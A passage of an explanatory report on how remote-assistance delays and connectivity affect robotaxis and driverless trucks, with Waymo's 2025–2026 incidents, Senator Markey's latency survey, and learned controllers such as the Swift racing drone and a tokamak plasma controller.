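Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, describes such a rule in its own letter to Markey. If a remote specialist doesn't respond for any reason, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. The truck therefore doesn't depend on a quick answer, though in a traffic jam it may have nowhere to go.

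#### Who had to move the cars?

Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers moved themselves. But the head of the city's emergency department testified that police had to help clear Waymo cars from at least four intersections, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Some officers called the company or a tow truck, and others moved the cars themselves. One of her staff spent nearly an hour on hold with Waymo. At the hearing, Waymo accepted responsibility for the poor communication that evening.

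In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. The robotics researcher Missy Cummings calls for federal rules that require backup remote operations. More remote staff would shorten the queue of cars waiting for help, but they couldn't assist a car that had lost its connection.

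Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, draws nearly the opposite conclusion, telling CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without cellular service and that the rules made them too dependent on a connection. His proposal to rely less on people would have avoided the queue but also removed a check that Waymo introduced out of caution.

Answering each car separately may not be enough. According to an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. A car at the back may have permission to drive but be unable to move until staff clear the one in front.

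#### What changed afterwards

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Waymo can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there no longer need to ask for confirmation at each dark signal. This should prevent the same queue from forming, but another large disruption could raise questions that cars still have to ask.

During San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, several autonomous vehicles stalled in traffic lanes and some reportedly ran out of battery power. Tow trucks got stuck in the same traffic, and some removals took three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. The mayor then asked California to require companies to keep disabled vehicles out of traffic lanes, share live data with cities, and prove in tests that their cars can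 handle large events.

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company suspended freeway driving everywhere. The department cited incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites, not communication delays. Days later, Waymo paused its San Francisco service before a storm (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). Several of its taxis had stalled in heavy rain the week before. Pausing early avoids the need to rescue many cars at once, but it works only for events that can be forecast.

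### When is remote advice too old?

Senator Markey asked seven companies how long messages take to travel between their vehicles and remote staff. The answers appear in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*:

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the United States | 150 ms | Not given |
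| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no equivalent limit for remote advice in research or federal rules. Advice such as "use the left lane" can stay valid for seconds, while a steering command can become wrong almost immediately. The companies also say their vehicles check advice against current conditions and reject unsafe advice.

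Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car directly at up to 10 miles an hour (4.5 m/s). It gives no figure for the delay, which is a particularly important omission because a car at that speed travels 1.3 m in 300 ms. Tesla says that staff can start to drive only when the car is stationary, and that the software limits speed and acceleration and checks connection quality.

A school-bus case raises doubts about whether vehicles always reject bad advice. Senator Markey's office cites a finding by the US National Transportation Safety Board that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote employee. The office asks whether a slow connection had given the employee an outdated view, but the board did not make that finding.

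### Learned controllers with a time budget

The racing drone Swift flies with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues report that it won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. Swift responds to what it senses in 40 ms, compared with an average of 220 ms for expert pilots. At 20 m/s, a drone travels 0.8 m in 40 ms and 4.4 m in 220 ms.

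Swift does all its sensing and computing on board, so it doesn't wait for a radio link. The team recorded how the real drone's perception and motion differed from the simulator's, then continued training with those differences included. The policy commands total thrust and rotation rates, and a conventional controller turns them into motor commands. That controller doesn't take over if the policy fails, and the team did not train Swift to recover after a crash.

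A controller has much less time to respond in a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds extremely hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a network to control the 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak in Lausanne (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, 2022). The network has to send commands every 0.1 ms, and only half of that time is available for its computation.

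The team met this limit by using a small network for the policy and a larger one for the critic, which runs only during training. Their simulator included delays, measurement noise and voltage errors. A conventional controller creates the plasma, then hands control to the learned policy at a preset time.

In 2023, learned controllers flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, in practice dogfights. Safety pilots were on board as backup and could switch the controllers off. DARPA, the US military's research agency, says the pilots never had to do so during the dogfights.

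### Accidents blamed on delay

No official finding in these cases attributes an injury or a crash to delay in a reinforcement learning controller. This is only weak evidence that such accidents are rare, because much of the relevant information is not public. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles. At a hearing on 9 January 2026, Waymo declined to give its number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the figures three weeks later.

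An investigator also needs timing records to identify delay as the cause of an accident. The records must show how old each observation was when the policy used it and when each command took effect. Without them, the investigator can mistake a late response for a bad decision.
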